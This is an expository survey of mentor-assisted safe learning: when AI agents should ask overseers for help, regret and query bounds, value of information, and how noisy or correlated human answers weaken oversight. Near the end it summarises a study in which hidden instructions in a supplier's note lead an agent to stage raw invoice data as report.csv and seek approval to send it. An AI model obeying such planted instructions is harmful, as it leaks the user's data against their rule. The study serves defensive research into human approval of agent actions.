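Plaut and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the agent can learn even when an opponent chooses the states. If only its VC dimension is finite, the states must be "smooth", which means that no group of states is more than 1/*σ* times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. With *σ* = 0.1, for example, an opponent can make a group of states at most ten times as likely as it is under that distribution. Smoothness stops the opponent from repeatedly presenting a box that weighs almost exactly as much as the mentor's limit, so the agent can learn the weight rule even though the rule has infinite Littlestone dimension.

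The agent also needs local generalization to carry an answer from one state to another. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the payoff of action *a* in state *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's action there. Local generalization requires that for any two states *s* and *s′*,

|*μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *m*(*s′*))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *s* and *s′*).

If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, its risk increases by at most *L* times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray. If a doctor says it is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too.

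The assumption fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm and the agent measures similarity by size alone. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent can do without that description if it has a distance oracle, a way to find out how far the current state is from the nearest one it has asked about. But much of the difficulty then falls to whoever builds the oracle, who has to get the distances right for differences that matter to safety.

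Neither assumption is enough without the other. The environments in the impossibility proof satisfy local generalization, but their mentors are too complicated to learn from. Plaut and colleagues also proved that without local generalization, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even if the class of policies has a finite VC dimension and the states are smooth. Local generalization would fail, for example, if a fragile box looked and weighed the same as the sturdy boxes around it.

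### An agent that asks when a state is unfamiliar

The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues adds a safety check to an ordinary learner. It has two settings, a distance *ε* and a number *k* of questions to ask at random. At each step:

1. The ordinary learner proposes an action, by a weighted vote among policies that approximate every policy the mentor might have.
2. The agent looks at the unfamiliar states it has asked about in the past, and picks out those where the mentor took the proposed action. It finds the distance from the current state to the nearest of them.
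3. If that distance is more than *ε*, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows, and stores the state with the answer.
4. If the distance is *ε* or less, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. Whether or not the state is familiar, there is also a probability of *k*/*T* that the agent asks in order to train the learner. Policies that disagree with the answer then lose weight in the vote.

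Suppose the mentor has lifted a box of 5 kg and refused one of 9 kg, and *ε* is 0.1 kg. The next box weighs 5.05 kg. If the learner proposes lifting it, the agent goes ahead, because the mentor lifted a box only 0.05 kg lighter. If the learner proposes refusing it, the agent asks the mentor, because the only box the mentor refused is 3.95 kg heavier.

The distance check ensures that whenever the agent acts without asking, it copies something the mentor did in nearly the same state. The action may still be wrong, but local generalization limits the added risk to *Lε*. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the total added risk is at most that number times *Lε*. An ordinary learner without the check might make only one mistake, but that mistake could be fatal. If the agent had the check but no training, it could make a slightly dangerous mistake on half of its steps, like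 the agent in the impossibility proof.

Li and colleagues' agent must never guess wrong, so it may have to ask almost as many questions as there are rules. An agent allowed to make minor mistakes does not have to ask that many.

### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one.

The argument starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. This learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the class has Littlestone dimension *d*, or on the order of *d* log *T* + 1/*σ* if the class has VC dimension *d* and the states are smooth. In the first reduction, the learner gets answers on only about *k* of the *T* steps, chosen at random. It makes at most *T*/*k* times as many mistakes as it would have made in *k* steps with an answer after each one. For example, an agent that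 gets an answer on one step in 32 may repeat a mistake about 32 times before an answer corrects it.

The second reduction adds the distance check, which makes the mistakes minor but requires more questions. In the worst case, the agent must ask often enough to have an answer for some state within *ε* of every state it visits. In *n* dimensions, that takes on the order of (*D*/*ε*)ⁿ questions, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two states it encounters.

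In the third reduction, the agent must also earn rewards in an MDP where some actions are irreversible. The algorithm stays the same. For any set of states, the proof defines catastrophe as failing to reach that set, and so shows that the agent reaches it almost as reliably as the mentor does. This works for every set at once because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on how catastrophe is defined.

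If the total added risk is at most *p*, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1) × *p*. With *p* = 1% and *T* = 1 million steps, this limit is about 10,000. If *p* stayed at 1% for longer jobs, the shortfall could grow in proportion to *T*, so the total risk has to approach zero as *T* grows.

According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier method had such a guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Earlier work with mentors assumed a finite number of states, and some of it also required the agent to start with a list of possible worlds.

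### How the count grows with the dimension of the state space

Plaut and colleagues set *ε* to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of numbers needed to describe a state. With two possible actions, the number of questions is then at most on the order of

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* + 1/*σ* + *D*ⁿ).

The 1/*σ* drops out if the Littlestone dimension is finite. With more than two actions, the agent runs a copy of the learner for each action, and the total number of questions is the sum over all the copies. The table uses only the power of *T* and leaves out everything in the second pair of brackets.

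| Dimension (*n*) | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The last column follows from the share of steps with a question, which is *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Setting this share to 1/100 gives *T* = 100^(2*n*+2), or 10^(4*n*+4). For an agent that takes one step per second, the 10⁸ steps needed in one dimension last about three years, while the 10⁴⁴ steps needed in ten dimensions would take more than 10²⁶ times the age of the universe. So the agent becomes self-sufficient in the mathematical sense, but with ten dimensions this takes too long to matter in practice.

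The factors left out can make the bound much larger. Doubling *D* doubles the last term when *n* = 1 but multiplies it by 1,024 when *n* = 10. The bound can then exceed the number of steps, in which case it doesn't rule out the agent asking a question at every step.

The safety guarantee improves just as slowly. The bound on total added risk is of order *L* × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)) × (*d* log *T* + 1/*σ*). With *L* = 1, *d* = 1 and the 1/*σ* term ignored, the formula gives 0.44 for one dimension and 7.4 for ten at a million steps. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the agent has no useful guarantee in ten dimensions, even though it asks on more than half of its steps.

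These figures are upper bounds, and nobody has shown that an agent needs to ask that many questions. The impossibility theorem concerns mentors who are too complicated to learn from, so it doesn't give a matching lower bound for simple ones. The upper bound has already come down once, from one with the exponent (4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2), which Plaut and colleagues proved for the algorithm in their earlier paper. At a million steps, that earlier bound gives 100,000 questions for one dimension and 720,000 for ten.

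The settings in the newer proof can also be improved. Setting both *k* and 1/*ε*ⁿ to *T*^(2*n*/(2*n*+1)) in the same formulas gives lower powers of *T* for the number of questions and for the regret compared with the mentor. The improvement is small when *n* is large. At a million steps, the number of questions falls from 32,000 to 10,000 for one dimension, but only from 534,000 to 518,000 for ten.

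An agent with the published settings would ask about as often as the table shows, even in a small and familiar environment. The random questions alone account for those numbers, and the agent keeps asking them at the same rate until the job ends.

### What stands between the theorem and a working agent

Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. They say this is because a space with many dimensions takes many questions to cover and the agent learns only by asking. They expect that starting the agent with recorded demonstrations would considerably reduce the number of questions.

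Detecting unfamiliar states is a harder problem. The proof assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. They also call it an open question whether the distances that existing detectors use satisfy local generalization. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied detection widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for agents, where the safety risks are greatest.

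The detector's more serious error is to classify an unfamiliar state as familiar, because the agent then doesn't ask, and the limit of *Lε* on the harm from a mistake no longer applies. Classifying a familiar state as unfamiliar only leads to an unnecessary question. A cautious designer would therefore set the detector to err toward classifying states as unfamiliar, although the agent would then ask more questions than the theorem allows for.

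The agent must also be able to observe everything relevant about its state. This is a weaker requirement than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose robot needs a list of the features that someone might care about. A mentor who always shuts the front door because of the cat passes on the habit without mentioning the cat. But if the mentor shuts the door only when the cat is nearby, a robot whose sensors can't detect the cat can't tell the two situations apart and may copy the wrong action.

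Computing time is also an obstacle. The learner keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class, and the known upper bound on that set's size is (41*T*)^*d*. For a million steps and a VC dimension of 3, that is about 7 × 10²² policies. Plaut and colleagues point to techniques from ordinary online learning that avoid listing every policy, but they haven't yet applied them to their algorithm.

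### Doing nothing, or handing over control

Two later papers change what the agent does when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor, because providing a human supervisor for every AI system may become impractical as the number of systems grows. The agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero reward, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad in unfamiliar situations.

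The agent asks no questions and has to learn from experience instead. Near the situations where its policy is known to work, it acts until the results show that acting there is harmful, accepting mistakes that are bad but tolerable. Further away, it always abstains. Its regret relative to the best choice at each step is of order *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for inputs too far away to try. When *n* is large, this regret also grows almost in proportion to *T*.

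Liaw and Plaut also proved that if every input is very unfamiliar, no agent can keep this regret to *o*(*T*), because an agent then has no safe way to find out where acting would be worthwhile. The approach works only if doing nothing is always safe, as it is for a robot standing in a hallway but not for a car on a motorway.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the mentor but removes the dependence on *n*. Its agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as −*L*, where *L* is now a large number chosen by the designer. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If its predicted reward drops to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor.

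The agent also hands control to the mentor at random, for a stretch of steps at a time, to learn what the mentor can achieve. If each step under the mentor's control counts as a query, these stretches take at most *T*^(2/3) × ln *T* / (4(1 − *γ*)) queries on average, where *γ* is the discount factor. With *γ* = 0.9, this bound is about 345,000 queries in a million steps, and it falls to 1% of steps after roughly 3 × 10¹¹ steps. The share falls more slowly than for Plaut and colleagues' agent with one dimension, but much faster than with ten.

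The expected number of handovers for safety grows with the complexity of what the agent has to avoid, but not with *T*. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *L* is large enough, the agent will never bring about a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The required *L* doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognize the event. The limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to *L*, so ten extra bits raise it about a thousandfold.

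The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will also avoid harmless actions that no mentor has tried. No computer can carry out the agent's calculations exactly, but Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate them. They say experiments will have to show whether any setting of *L* makes such an agent both safe and useful.

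## What prior knowledge saves, and when a question is worth asking

Plaut and colleagues' agent begins with no estimate of which actions are probably safe, while Ebtekar and Cohen's begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world the agent considers possible. A prior lets an agent estimate how useful an answer would be before asking for it, and can also let the agent treat one answer as evidence about many situations. Both benefits depend on how well the prior fits the world.

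### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from hearing an answer, before subtracting the cost of asking. For a question *q*, it is

VOI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) × max E[*V*(*π*) | *y*] − max E[*V*(*π*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, each maximum is over the available plans *π*, and E is the average over everything the agent still considers possible. The first part is the average value of the best plan once the agent has heard the answer. The second is the value of the best plan without it. The agent asks if VOI(*q*) is greater than the cost of asking.

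Take the robot that can cross the carpet in two minutes or make a ten-minute detour. Dirtying the carpet is as bad as losing somewhere between 0 and 20 minutes, and suppose the robot considers every value in that range equally likely. Crossing then costs 12 minutes on average, so the robot plans to take the detour. It could ask either of these questions:

- "Is the penalty at least 18?" After a yes, the detour is clearly best. After a no, the average penalty is 9, so crossing costs 11 and the detour is still best. Neither answer changes the plan, and the question is worth nothing.
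- "Is the penalty at least 8?" After a yes, the robot takes the detour. After a no, which has a probability of 0.4, the average penalty is 4. Crossing then costs 6 and saves four minutes, so the question is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 minutes.

The robot should ask the second question if answering takes the overseer less than 1.6 minutes. Learning the exact penalty would be worth no more than this answer, because the robot's choice depends only on whether the penalty is above or below 8.

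An agent that applies the rule to one question at a time can miss questions that are valuable together. Suppose a shortcut saves eight minutes but needs permission for both a door and a box, and the overseer would grant each with probability one half. Permission for only one of them doesn't open the shortcut, so each question has a value of zero on its own, but both together are worth ¼ × 8 = 2 minutes. To find such combinations, the agent has to plan whole sequences of questions, which takes far more computation.

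The same trade-off arises when people supply an agent's rewards during training. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), the agent chooses whether to accept a penalty to observe a reward, and a person does not have to provide rewards that the agent can already predict.

### How the rule treats a rare disaster

Minimax regret needs only a list of possibilities. Calculating the value of information also requires a probability for each one and a cost of asking in the same units as the rewards. According to Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, updating is quick with minimax regret, but one wrong answer can rule out the truth. The paper adds that methods based on probabilities can allow for wrong answers but take too much computing for some applications.

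The two rules differ most when a disaster is possible but unlikely. Suppose lifting a box saves one minute, and breaking its contents would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. Lifting the box could turn out 999 minutes worse than leaving it alone, while leaving it alone could waste only one minute. A robot following minimax regret therefore never lifts the box without permission, however unlikely the contents are to be fragile.

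If the chance of fragile contents is one in 10,000, lifting gains 0.9 minutes on average, and an answer is worth about six seconds. If a question takes 15 seconds of the overseer's time, a robot that follows the value of information will lift the box without asking. If the chance is one in 1,000, an answer is worth a full minute and the robot should ask. The robot can't tell from a few dozen boxes which probability is right, yet the decision depends on it. The decision depends just as much on the 1,000-minute figure, which is hard to set for a harm that nobody can repair.

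### Choosing questions about rewards

A prior over reward functions can also help an agent find what its designer forgot to mention. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) turn this into a series of questions for the designer.

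In their example, Alice is designing an agent that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a night flight. She adjusts the rewards until the agent picks the best ticket on offer, a $7 nonstop flight, but never thinks to penalize night flights. Her finished reward function shows only that she likes the $7 flight best. To learn more, the agent offers her two reward functions, one that would choose a $6 night flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than her favourite, but by picking the second reward function, Alice shows the agent that night flights bother her.

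The agent chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the agent can't predict the answer. The second term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward. Subtracting it makes the agent avoid questions that Alice could answer only by guessing.

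Mindermann and colleagues ran 20 queries per experiment with simulated people. In most experiments, the agent started with a million possible reward functions. Identifying one of a million takes at least 20 two-way choices or nine five-way choices. Choosing questions by information gain worked much better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty shrank. In a smaller test with 10,000 possible reward functions, as few as five questions with few options, even chosen at random, led to better decisions in new environments than asking for one complete reward function.

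Information gain and the value of information can rank questions differently. In the carpet example, asking whether the penalty is at least 18 provides about half a bit of information but has no value for the decision. The most informative question is whether the penalty is at least 10. It is worth 1.5 minutes, slightly less than the 1.6 minutes for asking whether the penalty is at least 8. Mindermann and colleagues had reason to prefer information gain, since their agent had to apply what it learned to 100 environments it had not seen.

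### Three agents that hand over to a mentor

If a mistake could be permanent, an agent can use its prior to decide when to let a mentor act in its place. Each step the mentor takes for the agent counts as a query.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent a list of *N* hypotheses, one of them true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The mentor must never enter a trap, meaning a state that permanently lowers the reward still available, and must have a probability above *ε* of taking a best action in every state. The agent works as follows:

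1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it hasn't discarded. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent hands the step to the mentor.
3. After each observation, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold *η*.

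The agent starts with ln *N* units of uncertainty, and each handover removes, on average, at least an amount proportional to *ηε*. The expected number of handovers is therefore at most on the order of ln *N*/(*ηε*). A low threshold *η* raises this limit, but a high one could discard the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most *η*(*N* − 1). With ten hypotheses, setting *η* to 0.001 keeps that probability below 1%. If *ε* = 0.1, the limit is then around 23,000 handovers, ignoring a constant factor. With 1,000 hypotheses, keeping the probability below 1% in the same way raises the limit to nearly seven million.

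The agent's reward approaches that of the best policy, even if the mentor's does not. If no action is a trap, a mentor who acts at random would be good enough.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of hypotheses. The agent takes the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to more than *β*, say 95%, and follows the plan that does best in the worst of them. To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, it draws one possible world and one possible description of the mentor at random, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It hands over if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Like the value-of-information rule, this makes the agent ask more often when the mentor might do much better.

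The agent also hands control to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, which protects it from disasters that have never happened. For any disaster within a chosen class, the prior includes a world that matches the real one until the disaster occurs and gives no reward from then on. No observation before the disaster can rule this world out. If *β* is high enough to keep it under consideration, any plan that causes the disaster has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids that plan or calls the mentor.

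Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is the first to cause the disaster is at most (1 − *β*)/*w*, where *w* is the prior probability of that warning world. If *w* is one in a million, guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% requires *β* to be at least 99.999999%. If *β* is 95%, the bound is 50,000, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The probability of a handover goes to zero over time, but they give no limit on the total number of handovers or on how long the decline takes.

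The third agent, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), has no rewards and only imitates a mentor. It keeps the most probable descriptions of the mentor, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it, and asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one description has the mentor lifting a box 70% of the time and leaving it 30%, and another has 50% for each. The agent lifts the box with probability 50%, leaves it with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

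Cohen and colleagues prove that if the agent's probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of the cubes is finite on average, even over an endless run. The expected number of queries in *T* steps therefore grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), but the constant is enormous. They simulated an agent that learns to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible descriptions of the mentor. The bound for this example is around 6 × 10¹⁹ queries. The agent made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many questions such an agent would ask in a problem this simple.

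An agent can also manage without a prior if the number of states is finite. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the agent specify a policy and request a record of where it would lead, so it can discover a trap without entering it. The number of steps in these records grows only as log *T*, and the regret, by their measure, grows as √*T*. But the regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states, as Plaut and colleagues point out, and in the real world an agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

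The table omits constants and compares only how fast the limits grow. For Kosoy's agent, the horizon means the effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor.

| Agent | Growth of the limit | Horizon of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maillard and colleagues | log *T* | 14 |
| Kosoy | *T*^(1/4) | 32 |
| Cohen and colleagues | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues, one dimension | *T*^(3/4) | 32,000 |
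| Plaut and colleagues, ten dimensions | *T*^(21/22) | 534,000 |

### If the prior leaves out the truth

All three agents with a prior need the truth to be among their hypotheses. If it isn't, an agent can become certain of something false and stop asking. Suppose a robot's only hypotheses are that the overseer minds it moving boxes and that the overseer doesn't. It asks whether it may move one box, and the overseer says yes. The robot assigns a probability of 1 to "doesn't mind", so every further question has a value of zero. But the overseer meant only that box, and objects to anyone moving the ones marked "fragile", which the robot never asks about.

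Mindermann and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in their simulations. When the true reward depended on combinations of features but the agent assumed a weighted sum, the agent became nearly certain of its conclusions but still made poor decisions in new environments. A designer therefore can't treat an agent's low uncertainty as proof that it has asked enough questions. The method also can't learn the importance of a feature that never appears in the training environment.

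One reply is to make the list of hypotheses so broad that it is very likely to include the truth. Like Ebtekar and Cohen, Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world that a computer program could simulate, which makes exact calculation impossible. A broader list also lowers each hypothesis's prior probability, which weakens the guarantees. For Cohen and colleagues' agent, halving the prior probability of the true description multiplies the limit on queries by about 2.5, if the designer adjusts the agent's caution to match.

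Both papers suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, so that the true hypothesis gains probability before the agent takes over. If each step rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, 20 steps can raise the true one from one in a million to near certainty. The gain is much smaller if the hypotheses differ only in rare situations, as they would for a mentor who treats one box in a thousand differently. Letting the mentor act first also doesn't help if the true hypothesis isn't among those the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model will match a real mentor exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would keep the agent nearly as safe, but they haven't proved it.

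A designer could also have the agent ask some questions at random, including ones it expects to be worthless. This would expose the error in the box example, but slowly. If the robot asks about one box in 50, it will on average mishandle 49 fragile boxes before it asks about one.

Avoiding a prior doesn't remove the problem either, because Plaut and colleagues' guarantee fails if the known class of policies doesn't include the mentor's policy.

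### When the agent knows more than the overseer

A question can also fail because the overseer doesn't act on it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show whether a shelf bracket is broken. The operator can't see this and puts the chance that it is broken at 30%. The operator values the retrieval at 430 if the bracket is sound and at −840 if it is broken, an average of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking carries a penalty of 100.

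Suppose the bracket is broken. If the operator treats the robot's question as routine, the retrieval still looks worth 49 on average, so the operator approves it. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking and probably brings down the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval and avoids the loss of 840.

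The robot doesn't know the operator's priorities, so it can't be sure the operator would want to stop it. If there is a 50% chance that the operator would, asking about a broken bracket gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. If the robot and the operator share an understanding of what a question means, asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above about 12%. If they don't, the operator steps in only if a broken bracket already seems more than 34% likely.

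Tong shows that the operator can come to take the questions seriously over repeated rounds, either by watching what happens or because the robot keeps asking. Learning by watching usually begins with an accident, because when the bracket is broken, the first retrieval topples the stack 70% of the time and drops the item another 20%. Asking as a signal carries a penalty of 100 and affects the operator's decision only from the next round, after the first dangerous retrieval has gone ahead. The signal also depends on the robot staying silent when the bracket is sound. If it asked about every retrieval, the operator would learn nothing about the bracket from a question.

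## When the answers are wrong

Tong's operator approved a dangerous retrieval because a sensor reading was missing. Overseers also misread questions, press the wrong button and fail to tell two options apart. Most of the question counts in the earlier sections assume that overseers never make these mistakes.

### One wrong answer can be final

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between plan A, worth 5, and plan B, worth 3 + *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 6. It asks whether *x* is at least 2. Suppose *x* is really 5, but the overseer says no by mistake. The agent rules out every value from 2 upwards, calculates a minimax regret of zero and picks A. The overseer loses 3, and the agent has no reason to ask anything else. More questions about *x* wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the agent would only ask about values below 2.

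Comparisons between whole options can expose a mistake, but they don't correct it. If an overseer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no possible preferences fit all three answers, so the agent has none to plan for. Vayanos and colleagues avoid this with an error budget, Γ. When the overseer says that one option is better, the agent concludes only that it is not worse by more than some error, and the errors in all the answers can add up to at most Γ. The overseer can then give inconsistent answers, but only about options that are close in value.

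The budget makes every answer less informative. With Γ = 1 in the example, an overseer who says that B is better than A shows only that *x* is at least 1, so the minimax regret falls from 2 to 1 instead of to zero. If the overseer gives the same answer *n* times, the same error counts against the budget *n* times, so it can be at most Γ/*n*. But when errors follow a normal distribution, Vayanos and colleagues increase the budget in proportion to √*n*. The possible loss then shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred answers.

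### Treating answers as evidence

A more common repair is to model the overseer's choices as partly random. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who compares options A and B, with values *R*(A) and *R*(B), chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

*β* measures how reliable the person is. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and when *β* is large they almost always pick the better option. The Boltzmann model extends this to any number of options by making the probability of each one proportional to e^(*βR*). *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) uses it for demonstrations as well as choices.

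If the agent's model allows for wrong answers, a wrong answer makes the overseer's true preferences seem less probable without ruling them out. If answers are right 90% of the time, a wrong one divides the odds in favour of the truth by nine, and the next right one restores them.

An agent must ask more questions when some of the answers are wrong. A yes/no answer that is always right can provide one bit of information. An answer that is right with probability *p* provides at most 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is 0.53 for *p* = 90% and 0.16 for *p* = 73%. Finding one rule among 1,024 takes 10 questions if every answer is right, but roughly 19 at 90% accuracy and 63 at 73%, however well the agent chooses them.

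These figures depend on the model being right. If the designer sets *β* too high, the agent trusts wrong answers almost as much as one that makes no allowance for error. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that people answer most reliably when the options differ most in value. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also struggle when the options are wholly dissimilar, because they have no common basis for comparison. In their model, a person's judgment of an option becomes noisier the further that option is from what the person wants, so choosing between two options that are both far from ideal is close to guessing, even if one is somewhat better. They tested the model on simulated responses and a set of text summaries, so it remains more a plausible assumption about people than a finding.

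### What repetition costs

The simplest protection against error is to put the same question to several people and follow the majority. Suppose each answer is right with probability ½ + *g*, independently of the others. The majority goes wrong only if the share of right answers falls at least *g* below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, puts the probability of that at no more than e^(−2*ng*²) for *n* answers. Setting this equal to the acceptable error *δ* gives

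*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*g*²).

For *δ* = 1%, the formula gives 15 answers at 90% accuracy and 44 at 73%. These are more than necessary, since adding up the exact probabilities shows that 5 and 23 are enough.

Either way, the number grows quickly as the options get closer in value. The table uses the Bradley-Terry model with *β* = 1 and the formula above.

| Difference in value | Chance of a right answer | Answers for 1% error |
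|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 15 |
| 1 | 73% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 154 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | About 3,700 |

A wrong choice between two nearly equal options loses only 0.1, so nobody needs to ask 3,700 people which is better. With permissions, however, an overseer may be close to guessing about something that matters a great deal.

### How errors add up

If each question has a 1% chance of producing a false permission, 100 questions have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of producing at least one. To keep the total below 1%, the agent has to reduce the chance for each question to 0.01%. At 90% accuracy, the formula gives 29 answers per question, or 2,900 in total, while an exact calculation gives only 13 and 1,300. The number of answers per question grows slowly with the number of questions. For 1,000 questions, the formula gives 36.

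An agent can avoid asking for many of these answers by not fixing the number in advance. At 90% accuracy, it can stop as soon as one side leads by five. The odds that this side is right are then 9⁵ to one, or about 59,000 to one. This takes about six answers per question on average, or 625 in all.

Majority voting also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The overseer can reverse a false refusal, but after a false permission the robot may break something that nobody can repair. A designer could therefore have the robot treat a feature as free only after four people in a row say yes, and as locked after the first no. At 90% accuracy, the chance of a false permission is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the robot never needs more than 400 answers for 100 questions.

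But this rule locks 34% of the features that the overseers would allow. If a route needs 20 permissions and the overseers would grant them all, the robot gets them all only about once in 4,600 attempts. A compromise is to require a lead of five for a yes and two for a no. False permissions are then even rarer, at about one in 60,000, and the robot gets all 20 permissions 78% of the time.

### Errors that more answers don't remove

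All these calculations assume that people make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one question in 100 misleads everyone who reads it. Even if the agent collects a thousand answers to each question, the chance of at least one false permission in 100 questions is still 63%.

Partly shared errors have a similar effect. If any two answers have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* answers reduce random error only as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent answers would. With *ρ* = 0.1, 29 answers are worth fewer than eight independent ones, and no number of answers is worth more than ten. Asking the same person again often helps even less, since they may remember what they said.

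*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that are likely to mislead many people in the same way. In one scenario, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw data into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

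Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe ones. If each reviewer independently had a 55% chance of approving any given unsafe request, a majority of 101 reviewers would approve it about 84% of the time, so adding reviewers would make the decision more likely to be wrong.

People approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. They approved 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action, 32.5% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when it also explained the combined effect of those steps. With 20 people per version, the last improvement could be due to chance. Adding the explanation did not reduce approvals when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, which stayed at 7 of 30. Between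 the simplest prompt and the fullest, refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.3% to 14.2%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33.

### How often people agree

Researchers often lack an answer key for judgments like these, so they report how often people agree. If two people each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time and err independently, they agree on 82% of questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. By the same calculation, 90% agreement corresponds to about 95% accuracy. Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy, so estimating accuracy this way can make people look more accurate than they are.

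People agree fairly often about whether something is risky. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators disagreed on 4.4% of 720 English cases when judging whether an AI model's answer was harmful. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of 84 actions by AI agents and were unanimous on 70. In *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people decided whether to allow a request or an answer, add a warning, check something first or refuse, and they agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases.

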